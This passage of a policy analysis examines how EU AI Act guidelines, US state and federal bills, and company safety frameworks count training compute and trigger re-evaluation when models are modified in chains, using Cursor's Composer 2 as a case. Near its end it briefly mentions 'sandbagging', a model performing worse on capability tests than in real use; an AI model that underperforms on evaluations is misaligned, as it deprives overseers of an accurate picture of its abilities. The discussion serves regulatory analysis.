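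Lawyers have advised their clients not to rely on the gap. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't specify whether one modifier's changes add up over time. It recommends that modifiers continuously track their changes in case the total creates a new model, because both Recital 111 and the life-cycle rule emphasise cumulative training. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* advises companies below the threshold to record why their changes don't meet it. A company that does both will have most of the figures a regulator would need to reconstruct its part of a chain.

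It is also unclear who is responsible for changes below the one-third threshold. Because the rules don't say, Orrick infers that the original provider is, even though it didn't make the changes, except possibly when the modifier sells the model under its own name. This is hard to reconcile with a life cycle that covers only the provider's own work. The original provider would also have difficulty meeting this responsibility, because the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell it about their changes. Orrick suggests that providers write reporting duties and audit rights into their licences. That could be risky for open-weight models, because a provider whose licence restricts modification may lose its open-source exemption.

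### Judging a model by its changed behaviour

Compute is a stand-in for a change in the model, and one alternative is to measure the change directly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) sets out how such a measurement might work. The Joint Research Centre (2025) published it with five other outside studies on general-purpose models, all from an expert project that also informed the guidelines. The study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

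Their preferred method gives each model a capability profile, a set of scores for broad abilities that reflects how difficult a task the model can manage in each. The distance between the original model and the modified one is

distance = Σ |original score − modified score|,

summed over the abilities. If the distance exceeds a set limit, the regulator may treat the modified model as new.

Pacchiardi and colleagues chose this sum over other measures because it suits a series of changes. Suppose one company raises a model's mathematics score by 0.5 and the next raises its science score by 0.5. The two steps add up to 1.0, which is also the distance between the first model and the last. A measure based on the largest change in any one score would give 0.5 for each step and 0.5 for the whole chain, leaving out the second company's contribution. The distances add up this way only if the changes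 don't reverse each other. If a later step erases an earlier gain, the final model may end up close to the first even though each step moved it a long way.

This makes it possible to add up a chain, but the choice of starting model remains a legal decision. With a limit of 0.8, both companies would pass if the regulator compared each model with its predecessor, but the second company would fail if the regulator compared its last model with its first. The study also leaves the limit to policymakers.

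The team considered a second method, which compares the two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions, including the probability each model gives to every option. It corrects for the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. This method picks up narrow changes that a profile may miss, but the result depends heavily on the questions chosen. The team prefers profiles because the Act concerns models with a wide range of abilities. However, training like Cursor's might leave a model's profile nearly unchanged if it made the model much better at software engineering and little else.

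Testing every modified model would be expensive, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also looked at stand-ins such as cost, data and compute. They found that linking these to changes in behaviour requires experiments. Some fine-tuning methods change a model with far less computation than others, and removing an ability is much easier than adding one. They propose applying each common method at several strengths to a range of models, measuring how the models' profiles change, and setting a compute limit only if compute predicts the change well. The one-third rule has not been tested this way. Such a limit might well differ between reinforcement learning, distillation and continued pretraining.

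Hacker and Holweg suggest a test that combines a compute threshold with a review of whether the modification creates or increases risks. In one of their examples, a company fine-tunes a model on hate speech, which might take very little compute and make the model no more capable, yet considerably more harmful. The review would help with a chain whose last step is small but dangerous, but less with eight harmless-looking steps that together make a much more capable model, unless the reviewer looked at all eight.

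### Composer 2 under these rules

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026, after the duties began to apply, so the rules cover the model if Cursor offers it in the European Union. The analysis below applies the published text and is not a finding by the Commission.

This part of the Act covers only general-purpose models, so a coding model that counts as narrow is exempt however much compute it used. The draft guidelines gave some support to treating coding models as narrow. They included the example of a model trained only on code, whose developer might show that it could do nothing else. The Commission left that example out of the final version and added a footnote stating that "text" includes code. A model that can write code and used more than 10^23 FLOP therefore meets the indicative test for a general-purpose model. Its developer can still argue that it performs only a narrow set of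 tasks, like the final guidelines' examples of models that transcribe speech or play chess.

Hacker and Holweg think the draft's example is wrong in any case. They argue that programming is used in finance, medicine, defence and most other fields, so a model that can write software for all of them performs many different tasks in one format. They would reserve the narrow category for tools that, for example, correct syntax or complete lines in one programming language. They also argue that one developer can put safeguards into a coding model more cheaply than the thousands of companies that build on it can.

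Composer 2 would probably have counted as general-purpose even under the draft. Its parameters come from Kimi K2.5, a general model, and it follows vague requests in ordinary language, plans long tasks and explains its work. Cursor wanted a specialist model, but the Act's definition depends on what a model can do, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". The best evidence against classifying Composer 2 as general-purpose would be tests showing that Cursor's training had destroyed most of K2.5's other abilities.

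If Composer 2 is general-purpose, it clearly meets the one-third rule. A modification exceeds a third of the original compute whenever the original model accounts for less than 75% of the total. Cursor put the base model's share at about a quarter, so the compute it added was about nine times the threshold. The doubts about that figure are too small to change the result. The Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications might meet its criterion, and Composer 2 met it within a year.

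Cursor is then the provider of Composer 2, with duties limited to its own modification unless the model has systemic risk. Composer 2 doesn't inherit systemic-risk status from K2.5, which is below 10^25 FLOP on Moonshot's published figures. But the cumulative count includes K2.5's training, which brings Composer 2 to an estimated 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Article 51(2) presumes high-impact capabilities at that level. Dropping the draft's sum test doesn't change this result, because Cursor became a provider through the one-third rule. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to Composer 2.5.

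Cursor could try to rebut the presumption by showing that Composer 2 does not match the most advanced models at the time of the notification. The Commission would look at benchmark results and at how far the compute exceeds the threshold. Hacker and Holweg object to such a moving standard because a model could drop out of the class while remaining just as dangerous. Composer 2 would be compared with the leading models of March 2026. It was close to them in coding, so Cursor's best argument would be that it was weaker in other fields, and Cursor would have to supply the test results to prove it.

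## How United States laws count later modifications

American lawmakers have mostly used a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the European one, and have copied much of each other's wording. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027. A bill in Congress would override all three laws.

Two examples help compare the definitions. One is a Composer-like model with a total of 2 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, most of which the last developer added to another developer's base model. The other is a near-threshold model, which starts with a training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP and receives two additions of 6 × 10^24 each. Its total is 9.6 × 10^25 after one addition and 1.02 × 10^26 after both.

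### Three rules that did not last

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, contained two complementary definitions, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains. One described "dual-use foundation models" by their abilities and included models that someone could easily modify to make them dangerous. The other set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, with a lower figure for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and had no clause on fine-tuning. A Composer-like model was clearly below the threshold, but the developer of the near-threshold model could have argued that only the first run counted.

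The California Legislature's *SB 1047* set explicit rules for modified models in 2024. It covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. With less fine-tuning than that, the result was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer still had to take reasonable care that the derivative did not create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill therefore always made someone responsible for a lightly modified version of a covered model, which the European one-third rule doesn't clearly do.

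The bill did much less about smaller base models. Cursor added an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to Kimi K2.5 to make Composer 2.5. That exceeded the bill's fine-tuning threshold, but the threshold applied only to covered models, and Kimi K2.5 was far too small to be one. The near-threshold model would probably not have been covered either, because its base was not covered and nothing in the bill required later fine-tuning to be added to the original run. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his objections was that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered.

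In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have restricted exports of the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the department announced that it would withdraw it.

### What California adds up

California's current law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. This total must include computing for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning ..." that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model".

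A developer that works alone therefore can't stay below the threshold by dividing its training. The near-threshold model becomes a frontier model two-thirds of the way through the second addition. The developer's duties may begin earlier, because SB 53 also covers anyone who has started training a model and "intends to use" enough compute. A company that plans both additions from the outset is arguably a frontier developer when the base run begins. If it decides on the second addition later, it becomes one when it starts that addition.

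In practice, such a case would be hard to prove. The final total exceeds the threshold by only 2%, far less than the usual error in estimates of training compute. Unlike the European guidelines, SB 53 has no rule on measurement error.

Some kinds of step fit California's wording better than others. Continued pretraining isn't on the list, but it is surely a "material modification" if fine-tuning is one. A merge of four models has several original training runs, and the definition refers to only one. In distillation, the student may contain none of the teacher's parameters, so it is hard to call the teacher a model that the developer modified. SB 53 also has no rule on the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the European Commission usually counts. Nor does SB 53 define "material", so a developer might argue that a very small step is immaterial and can be left out. The words "any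 subsequent fine-tuning" weaken that argument.

None of this affects the Composer-like model, because even with all inherited compute included, its total would have to be 2.5 to 5 times larger to reach SB 53's threshold. The European Union, however, would presume that it has high-impact capabilities.

### Whose compute counts

It is less clear whether a company that starts from somebody else's model must count the compute spent on that base model. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks it probably must. The definition of a frontier model supports this reading, because it is based on the compute that went into the model, including the original training run, and does not require the same developer to have carried out that run.

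But SB 53 places its duties on developers, and its definition of a frontier developer, which Curl doesn't examine, is narrower. It covers a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. In ordinary language, a company that downloads a base model has not used the computing power that trained it. If only a company's own compute counts, a company could take a base model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, add another 9 × 10^25, and release a frontier model without being a frontier developer. The company that trained the base model wouldn't be one either, so nobody would have duties under SB 53 for a model trained with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in total.

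There are also good arguments for counting inherited compute toward a developer's total under SB 53. The developer definition refers back to the frontier-model definition, which includes the original run, so inherited compute could be part of what the developer has "used". The phrase about intended use has a purpose on either reading, because it covers models whose training isn't finished. SB 53 also instructs courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes.

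The legislature wanted to track the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it, and those purposes conflict here. If the whole chain counts, anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer, even if the fine-tuning takes one afternoon. Counting only a company's own compute fits the developer definition better, but the case for counting the whole chain is strong enough that a company near the threshold would be unwise to ignore it.

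A chain of three companies makes a third reading possible. The modification clause refers to changes that "the developer" makes, so the total might count the original run and the last company's own work but not the work of any company in between. That would be odd, and the word "include" suggests the list isn't complete. The table shows the near-threshold model's final total, in FLOP, under each reading.

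| Who makes the two additions | Whole chain | Original run and the last company's work | Last company's own compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original developer | 1.02 × 10^26 | 1.02 × 10^26 | 1.02 × 10^26 |
| One other company | 1.02 × 10^26 | 1.02 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Two other companies, one each | 1.02 × 10^26 | 9.6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 |

The training is the same in all three rows, but with two other companies the total exceeds 10^26 only if the whole chain counts.

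Corporate groups could exploit the same uncertainty. SB 53 combines the revenue of a developer and its affiliates (companies under common control) but has no matching clause for their compute. If only a company's own compute counts, a group might assign each stage of training to a different subsidiary. A court would probably reject an obvious arrangement of this kind, but it would have to rely more on the law's purpose than its wording.

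Counting the whole chain also requires information that companies may not have. Curl points out that Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used to train Qwen, so neither a company that fine-tunes Qwen nor a regulator can be sure of the total. SB 53 does little to help, because the transparency report it requires must include a model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but need not state its base model or training compute. The European guidelines provide a substitute figure for when the base model's compute is unknown, but SB 53 does not.

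### Changes to a model that is already covered

Once a model has passed the threshold, the developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified version". SB 53 doesn't define the phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial.

SB 53 lets a company choose whether to measure changes against a moving baseline, such as the previous version, or a fixed one, such as the last version it reported on. But a large developer has to follow the method it publishes or risk a fine.

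### New York and the lost distillation clause

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further than California's law. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train. It also covered models made by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model, including by training a smaller model on its outputs.

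Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* confirms this. It repeals the original article and replaces it with California's threshold of 10^26 operations and, almost word for word, California's clause on later modifications.

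New York therefore lost the only American rule that depended on the teacher model as well as the student. The clause would have applied only if the teacher itself exceeded 10^26 operations, so it would not have covered models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which was far below that. According to A&O Shearman's description, it would also have excluded models distilled from other distilled models. And if the teacher was a competitor's closed model, the state would have had to prove where the training data came from, which the American agencies and the Chinese companies now dispute.

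Curl suggests that California may need to count a teacher's compute to prevent a company from training a large model privately and releasing only a small model distilled from it. SB 53 would still apply to the company in that case, because training the teacher makes it a frontier developer. It must report critical safety incidents involving the teacher and, if the company is large enough, send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using the teacher internally. But releasing the distilled model requires no transparency report.

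New York's law copies California's uncertainty about whose compute counts, but it adds a useful definition of "person" that includes a "group of persons acting in concert". Several subsidiaries that train a model in stages under a common plan could therefore count as a single developer, and so could separate companies that coordinate. The definition wouldn't cover companies that only build on each other's public releases, because they have no common plan.

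New York can also settle the question more easily, because a new office in its Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the act and could use them to explain how to count inherited compute. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a regulation can generally interpret a statutory definition but not override it, so the rules would have to stay within the act's existing wording. An early version of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition, but the legislature removed that power, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

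SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature. It does not let the department change them itself, though Curl writes as though it could. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page reproduces the definitions without interpreting them, and invited public comments until June 2026. The first report is due on 1 January 2027. In August, the state's register, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no reports as filed.

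The department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training if the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check. Counting only a company's own compute makes it easier for the company to tell, since it knows its own plans. It doesn't clearly make it easier for outsiders to check, since Cursor's contribution to the Composer models was much harder for them to estimate than Moonshot's.

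### How large the company must be

SB 53 imposes most of its duties on "large frontier developers". A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers need only report critical safety incidents, publish a basic transparency report, avoid false statements about risk and protect whistleblowers.

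New York's amended law and the law Illinois adopted in July 2026 also have the same revenue test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Under that threshold, a Composer-like model is outside the Illinois law too. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says large developers in Illinois will need an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

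The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), measures spending on AI development as well as revenue. Both tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

| Rule | Revenue | Spending on AI |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | over $500 million in a year | no test |
| New York's original version | no test | over $5 million of compute on one frontier model and $100 million in total |
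| FRONTIER Act, large developer | over $50 million in 36 months | at least $1 billion in 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | over $5 billion in 36 months | at least $10 billion in 36 months |

A revenue test can include companies that have little to do with AI development. Curl's example is Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively. If the base model were large enough and inherited compute counted, fine-tuning it for customer service could make Airbnb a large frontier developer. He recommends counting compute across the whole chain but limiting the law to companies with a substantial AI business. The FRONTIER Act's spending test would set roughly that limit, since few companies outside the industry spend $1 billion on AI development in three years.

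Neither kind of test works well for a chain of small companies. Suppose ten independent firms, each with $60 million in annual revenue, train a model in turn until its total passes 10^26 FLOP. Their combined revenue exceeds $500 million, but building on another firm's model doesn't make two firms affiliates, so none of them is a large frontier developer. The last firm is at most an ordinary frontier developer, and only if inherited compute counts. Even then, neither California nor New York can fine it for failing to publish its report, because both states' civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

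A single small company could also benefit from this exemption without a chain. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, so a well-funded start-up could pay for the whole run before it had much revenue. The chain lowers the cost to about $7 million per firm. The California legislature knowingly left small developers largely alone. It stated in SB 53 that their models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need to pass further laws.

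A change of ownership can quickly end the exemption. Now that SpaceX has bought Cursor, for example, the two companies' revenues count together. This matters for any model Cursor trains with more than 10^26 FLOP, but not for the Composer models, which are below that level.

### Federal bills that would replace the state laws

SB 53 does not apply where a conflict with federal law preempts it, and Congress has considered several proposals that would preempt state rules. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month. By September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the bill beyond its referral to two House committees. That month, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described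 a separate Senate draft that would also override state AI laws.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers where these duties concern catastrophic risk from frontier models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the Act's targets. If Congress passed the Act, how to count a chain of training steps would depend largely on the federal definitions.

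Those definitions follow California's closely, with the same threshold and nearly the same list of later training. A Composer-like model would be exempt, and a single developer that made both additions to the near-threshold model by fine-tuning would be covered. For a chain of companies, the bill's wording favors counting inherited compute slightly more than California's does. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and omits California's phrase about what the person has used. A company could still argue that the quoted words refer to its own computing power.

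The House bill's definition of a modification also fits continued pretraining poorly, a problem that California's law doesn't have. California counts "other material modifications", while the House bill counts any "other substantial modification", which it defines as "a significant change in how such model is deployed". Its examples include releasing a model's parameters and adding a new feature, neither of which has to involve training. If the two additions to the near-threshold model were continued pretraining, its developer could argue that the total was still 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

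An Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set criteria for substantial modifications, and could use them to reduce this problem. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If chains of smaller steps produced dangerous models with totals below 10^26 FLOP, only Congress could bring them under the act, and states would have little room to regulate them in the meantime.

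## Triggers based on capability tests or on the company

The largest AI companies also follow their own safety policies, which depend mainly on what a model can do. No company can run a full set of safety tests on every saved copy of a model, so each policy needs a rule for when to test again. For a chain of small training steps, this rule matters as much as a law's rule for adding up compute. If the rule is based only on the newest step, the chain may never trigger a test.

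### The first retesting rules

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all started with rules based on "effective compute", which gives credit for better algorithms as well as for more operations:

increase in effective compute = increase in training compute × increase in algorithmic efficiency

If a company trains its next model with three times the compute and methods that are three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. In practice, a company has to infer effective compute from test results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined a K-fold increase as the improvement on relevant tasks that would come from multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K. This is close to Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain, but it applies to a whole model instead of a single technique.

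The policy required a comprehensive assessment once a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A model qualified if automated tests in risky subjects showed at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements, such as better prompts and scaffolds, had accumulated. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the official in charge of the policy ordered an assessment.

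Anthropic used a six-month limit for post-training because it had no good measure of how much post-training improved a model. It planned to track effective compute during pretraining, so the time limit was the main trigger for reassessing a model after a chain of post-training steps. If Cursor had been under the same policy and had fully assessed Composer 2 in March 2026, the time limit would not have required another assessment for Composer 2.5 in May, so only the automated tests could have triggered one, even though the new model was far better at difficult software repairs.

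The limit was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy updates page that it once finished its evaluations three days late, and that some of them lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting. In October 2024 it extended the limit to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. It also dropped a rule that tests should leave a sixfold margin of effective compute before a model became dangerous, because nobody could predict such a margin with confidence.

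Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's beta framework of December 2023 called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. All three companies have since abandoned these numbers.

### What the companies require now

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model Anthropic offers to the public on a given date, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed.

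In announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) explains that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. The announcement doesn't discuss the fourfold rule, but the same problem affects that rule, because an exact trigger for testing is less useful when the test can't show whether the risk is high or low.

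In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, GovAI welcomes the added transparency but notes that the new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. GovAI also worries that competitors will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, the company runs a lighter check when it finishes a post-training run. This check looks for important new abilities, or clear improvements in existing ones, since the last version that had a full assessment. The company must repeat the full assessment if it finds such changes and believes they could undermine its case that the model's risks are acceptable. The framework doesn't explain why the company dropped the sixfold rule.

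These checks on later versions matter because Google DeepMind treats two versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same "foundational training run". By that definition, OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series would all be versions of GPT-4o if SemiAnalysis is right about their origins. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

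OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". OpenAI explained that progress in reasoning let it improve models more often and with less training, so it needed automated tests that could keep up, backed by occasional deeper studies. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach.

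A footnote adds that if a model stayed below OpenAI's "High" threshold, models that OpenAI fine-tunes or distils from it will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe their capability has risen significantly. The framework doesn't specify whether to measure that rise from the previous release or from the last model OpenAI tested in full.

### Updates under the European Code of Practice

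Companies whose models have systemic risk can show that they meet their duties under the AI Act by signing and following the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories must explain to the AI Office, in a Model Report, why they consider a model's risks acceptable.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company, a signatory to the Code, applies it to updates. OpenAI will revise a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the case for accepting the risks. This could happen if further post-training changes the model's capabilities, if OpenAI builds the model into a riskier product, or if there is a serious incident. OpenAI also runs lighter evaluations at certain points, such as when it releases an updated model, to check whether the report needs revising.

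OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the report for its most capable models. It will not update the report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code.

Appendix 2.2 of the Code sets the conditions for that last exemption. The company compares its model with a "safe reference model", which must either have completed the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must not create materially different ways for harm to occur and must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks. The company may disregard minor gains on those benchmarks if they don't materially raise the risk.

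Under the Code, a model that skipped the full assessment because it resembled another model can't serve as the reference for the next one. Without this rule, a company could compare each model with the one before, disregard a small gain each time, and end up with a model far more capable than any it had fully assessed.

### Which model to compare with

Suppose a company's policy requires a full test after a 50% gain in capability, on whatever scale it uses. The company then releases five updates, each 10% more capable than the one before. Together they give

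1.1^5 ≈ 1.61,

or a gain of 61%.

| Update | Gain over the last release | Gain over the last tested model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 10% | 61% |

If the policy compares each update with the last release, it never requires a test, however long the series continues. If it instead compares each update with the last tested model, the fifth update triggers a test and becomes the new baseline. Resetting the baseline is reasonable because a full test measures what the model can do, not only how much it has changed.

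Comparing consecutive releases can also fail in practice, because a 10% gain may be smaller than the random variation in a test. A company could honestly find no significant change five times in a row.

Even with the right baseline, a high threshold takes a long time to reach in small steps. At 10% a step, effective compute would have risen fourfold only at the fifteenth update. A company releasing an update every month would have reached Anthropic's six-month limit long before that, so the time limit gave better protection against slow accumulation than the fourfold rule.

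Google DeepMind's current rule uses the last fully assessed checkpoint as its baseline, but it sets no fixed interval between assessments. Anthropic's rule has a weaker baseline, because a model becomes part of it once Anthropic has analysed the model's risks in any public document, including the system card released with it. If every system card contains such an analysis, each release is compared with the one just before it, and a slow accumulation of small gains never triggers a separate analysis. Anthropic's rule is stronger on timing, however, because the regular Risk Report would still cover the improved model within six months.

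Anthropic has also used a fixed baseline. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Training in small steps doesn't help a developer avoid such a report, because every later model is compared with the same baseline.

Medical device regulation offers a precedent for counting changes together. In the United States, many devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The manufacturer needs a new clearance for any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In guidance from 2017, the FDA tells manufacturers to compare a changed device with the most recently cleared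 version and to consider the cumulative effect of all changes since then. Several changes that each look minor can therefore require a new submission when taken together. A manufacturer that decides against a submission should record its reasons, which inspectors can then check.

The precedent works less well for AI models built by several companies. The guidance is for a manufacturer that changes its own device and has records of all earlier changes, but Cursor had no such records for Moonshot's training. It is also easier to judge whether a change affects safety for a device with a stated intended use than for a general-purpose model that may have thousands of uses.

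The FDA's approach also doesn't stop gradual change altogether. Each new clearance resets the baseline, and a manufacturer can get one by comparing its device with an earlier device that was itself cleared by comparison. A long series of clearances can therefore end with a device very different from the first, which critics call "predicate creep". A full capability test should avoid this problem, as long as it measures the model against a fixed level of danger and not against an earlier model.

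### What a test can miss

A test shows only what the testers manage to get out of a model, and later users may get more. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It tests models at their highest settings, with the best scaffolds available and with refusals mostly removed. It says testers should also fine-tune a model if the company plans to release the model's parameters. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed for improvements that a moderately resourced group could make in the months after testing, including by fine-tuning a stolen copy. Anthropic admitted that the effect of these improvements was very difficult to estimate.

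Precautions in capability testing can be effective against cheap improvements. AISI found that leading models could complete much longer hacking tasks with 20 times as many tokens, but a company can run its own tests with that larger budget. It can also test with several scaffolds, whose gains vary widely between tasks.

The results of further training are much harder to anticipate when it uses a lot of compute. On the day Kimi K2.5 was released, a careful tester could have measured how well it wrote software. But to find out what Composer 2.5 would be able to do, the tester would have had to repeat Cursor's training, which took far more compute than Moonshot's. Allowing for what a moderately resourced group might do would not have covered this either.

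The later developer can test its own model, but a voluntary policy binds only the company that adopts it. A compute rule has an advantage in this case because it can take effect before a large training run begins. Only a capability test can detect the effect of a prompt or scaffold that adds no training compute.

A law could use both compute and capability triggers. Transformer notes that some versions of California's SB 1047 covered models above a compute threshold as well as models with similar capabilities. It calls this "a bit of a fudge" but defends it as necessary in a fast-moving industry. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, would go further and have Congress order a capability-based federal definition of frontier models, which the government would update over time.

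Any such definition would have the same ambiguity that Anthropic described in biology. Two competent testers could disagree about whether a model had crossed the line, and a company's legal duties would depend on which of them was right. A model may also perform worse in a test than it would in real use, which OpenAI's framework calls "sandbagging". If OpenAI can't overcome this with better testing, it plans to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

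### Regulating the company instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, who later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large AI developers as companies, instead of particular models or their uses. A legislature could identify those companies by their spending on AI, for example, so the trigger would not depend on compute or test results.

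For a developer that works alone, this removes most of the problems with chains of training steps. Dividing a training run into ten parts gains the company nothing, because its duties don't depend on the size of any run. A regulator doesn't have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one, how to count a teacher's compute, or whether a merged model's ancestor counts once or four times. The law can also cover models the company uses only internally. Anthropic's Risk Reports already work similarly, since they describe the company's models and actions as of a certain date and aren't tied to a single release.

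*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives another reason to consider this approach. Applying every requirement to two models that differ only by a little fine-tuning could waste effort. The paper suggests that policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or whole "model families", but it doesn't work out how.

A company-based rule should also age better than a compute threshold. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 post in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, notes that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after its release. The post accepts that a compute threshold was a reasonable way to describe the models that the four largest companies would train over the next couple of years. If those companies were the real target, a law could describe them directly.

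According to Caputo (2025), the indirect method worked for a time because frontier pretraining took so many chips that regulators could see which companies were doing it. They could then place the burden on the large firms best able to bear it. Caputo sees growing evidence that this period is ending. A company-based rule would keep the focus on large firms even if pretraining became a small part of their work. The revenue tests in American state laws wouldn't keep that focus, because they apply only after a company has passed the compute threshold.

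The main objection is that a chain of many small firms would escape a test based on company size. In the earlier European example, eight companies in turn raised a model's training compute tenfold, and the most expensive step cost about $3.5 million. A size threshold low enough to include those firms would also include many ordinary software companies. Casper and colleagues propose treating several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. This partial remedy would cover firms that agree to split a project, but not firms that build on each other's public releases without such an agreement.

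A single medium-sized company might escape as well. Cursor has said it has tens of thousands of GPUs. If it had 20,000 and paid $2 an hour for each, it would spend about $350 million a year on them. A law that covered only companies spending $1 billion a year on AI could then have missed Cursor when it released Composer 2.5, a model close to the frontier in coding. The law would probably cover Cursor now that SpaceX owns it.

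A reasonable reply to the objection about small firms is that somebody has to pay for a strong base model, and so far that has usually been a large company. For example, NVIDIA's steps for Llama-Nemotron Ultra were small, but both NVIDIA and Meta, which trained the base model, would count as large developers on almost any definition. No known chain of small firms has produced a frontier model. A law could also require large developers to consider what others might do with a model before they release its parameters, as OpenAI's framework already does in part.

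That duty would help with the first few modifications but not with the eighth, which the original developer cannot realistically predict. The objection is therefore a good reason not to use company size as the only trigger. A legislature could add a compute threshold for models from smaller firms, but it would have to decide how to count the compute that each firm inherited from the others.

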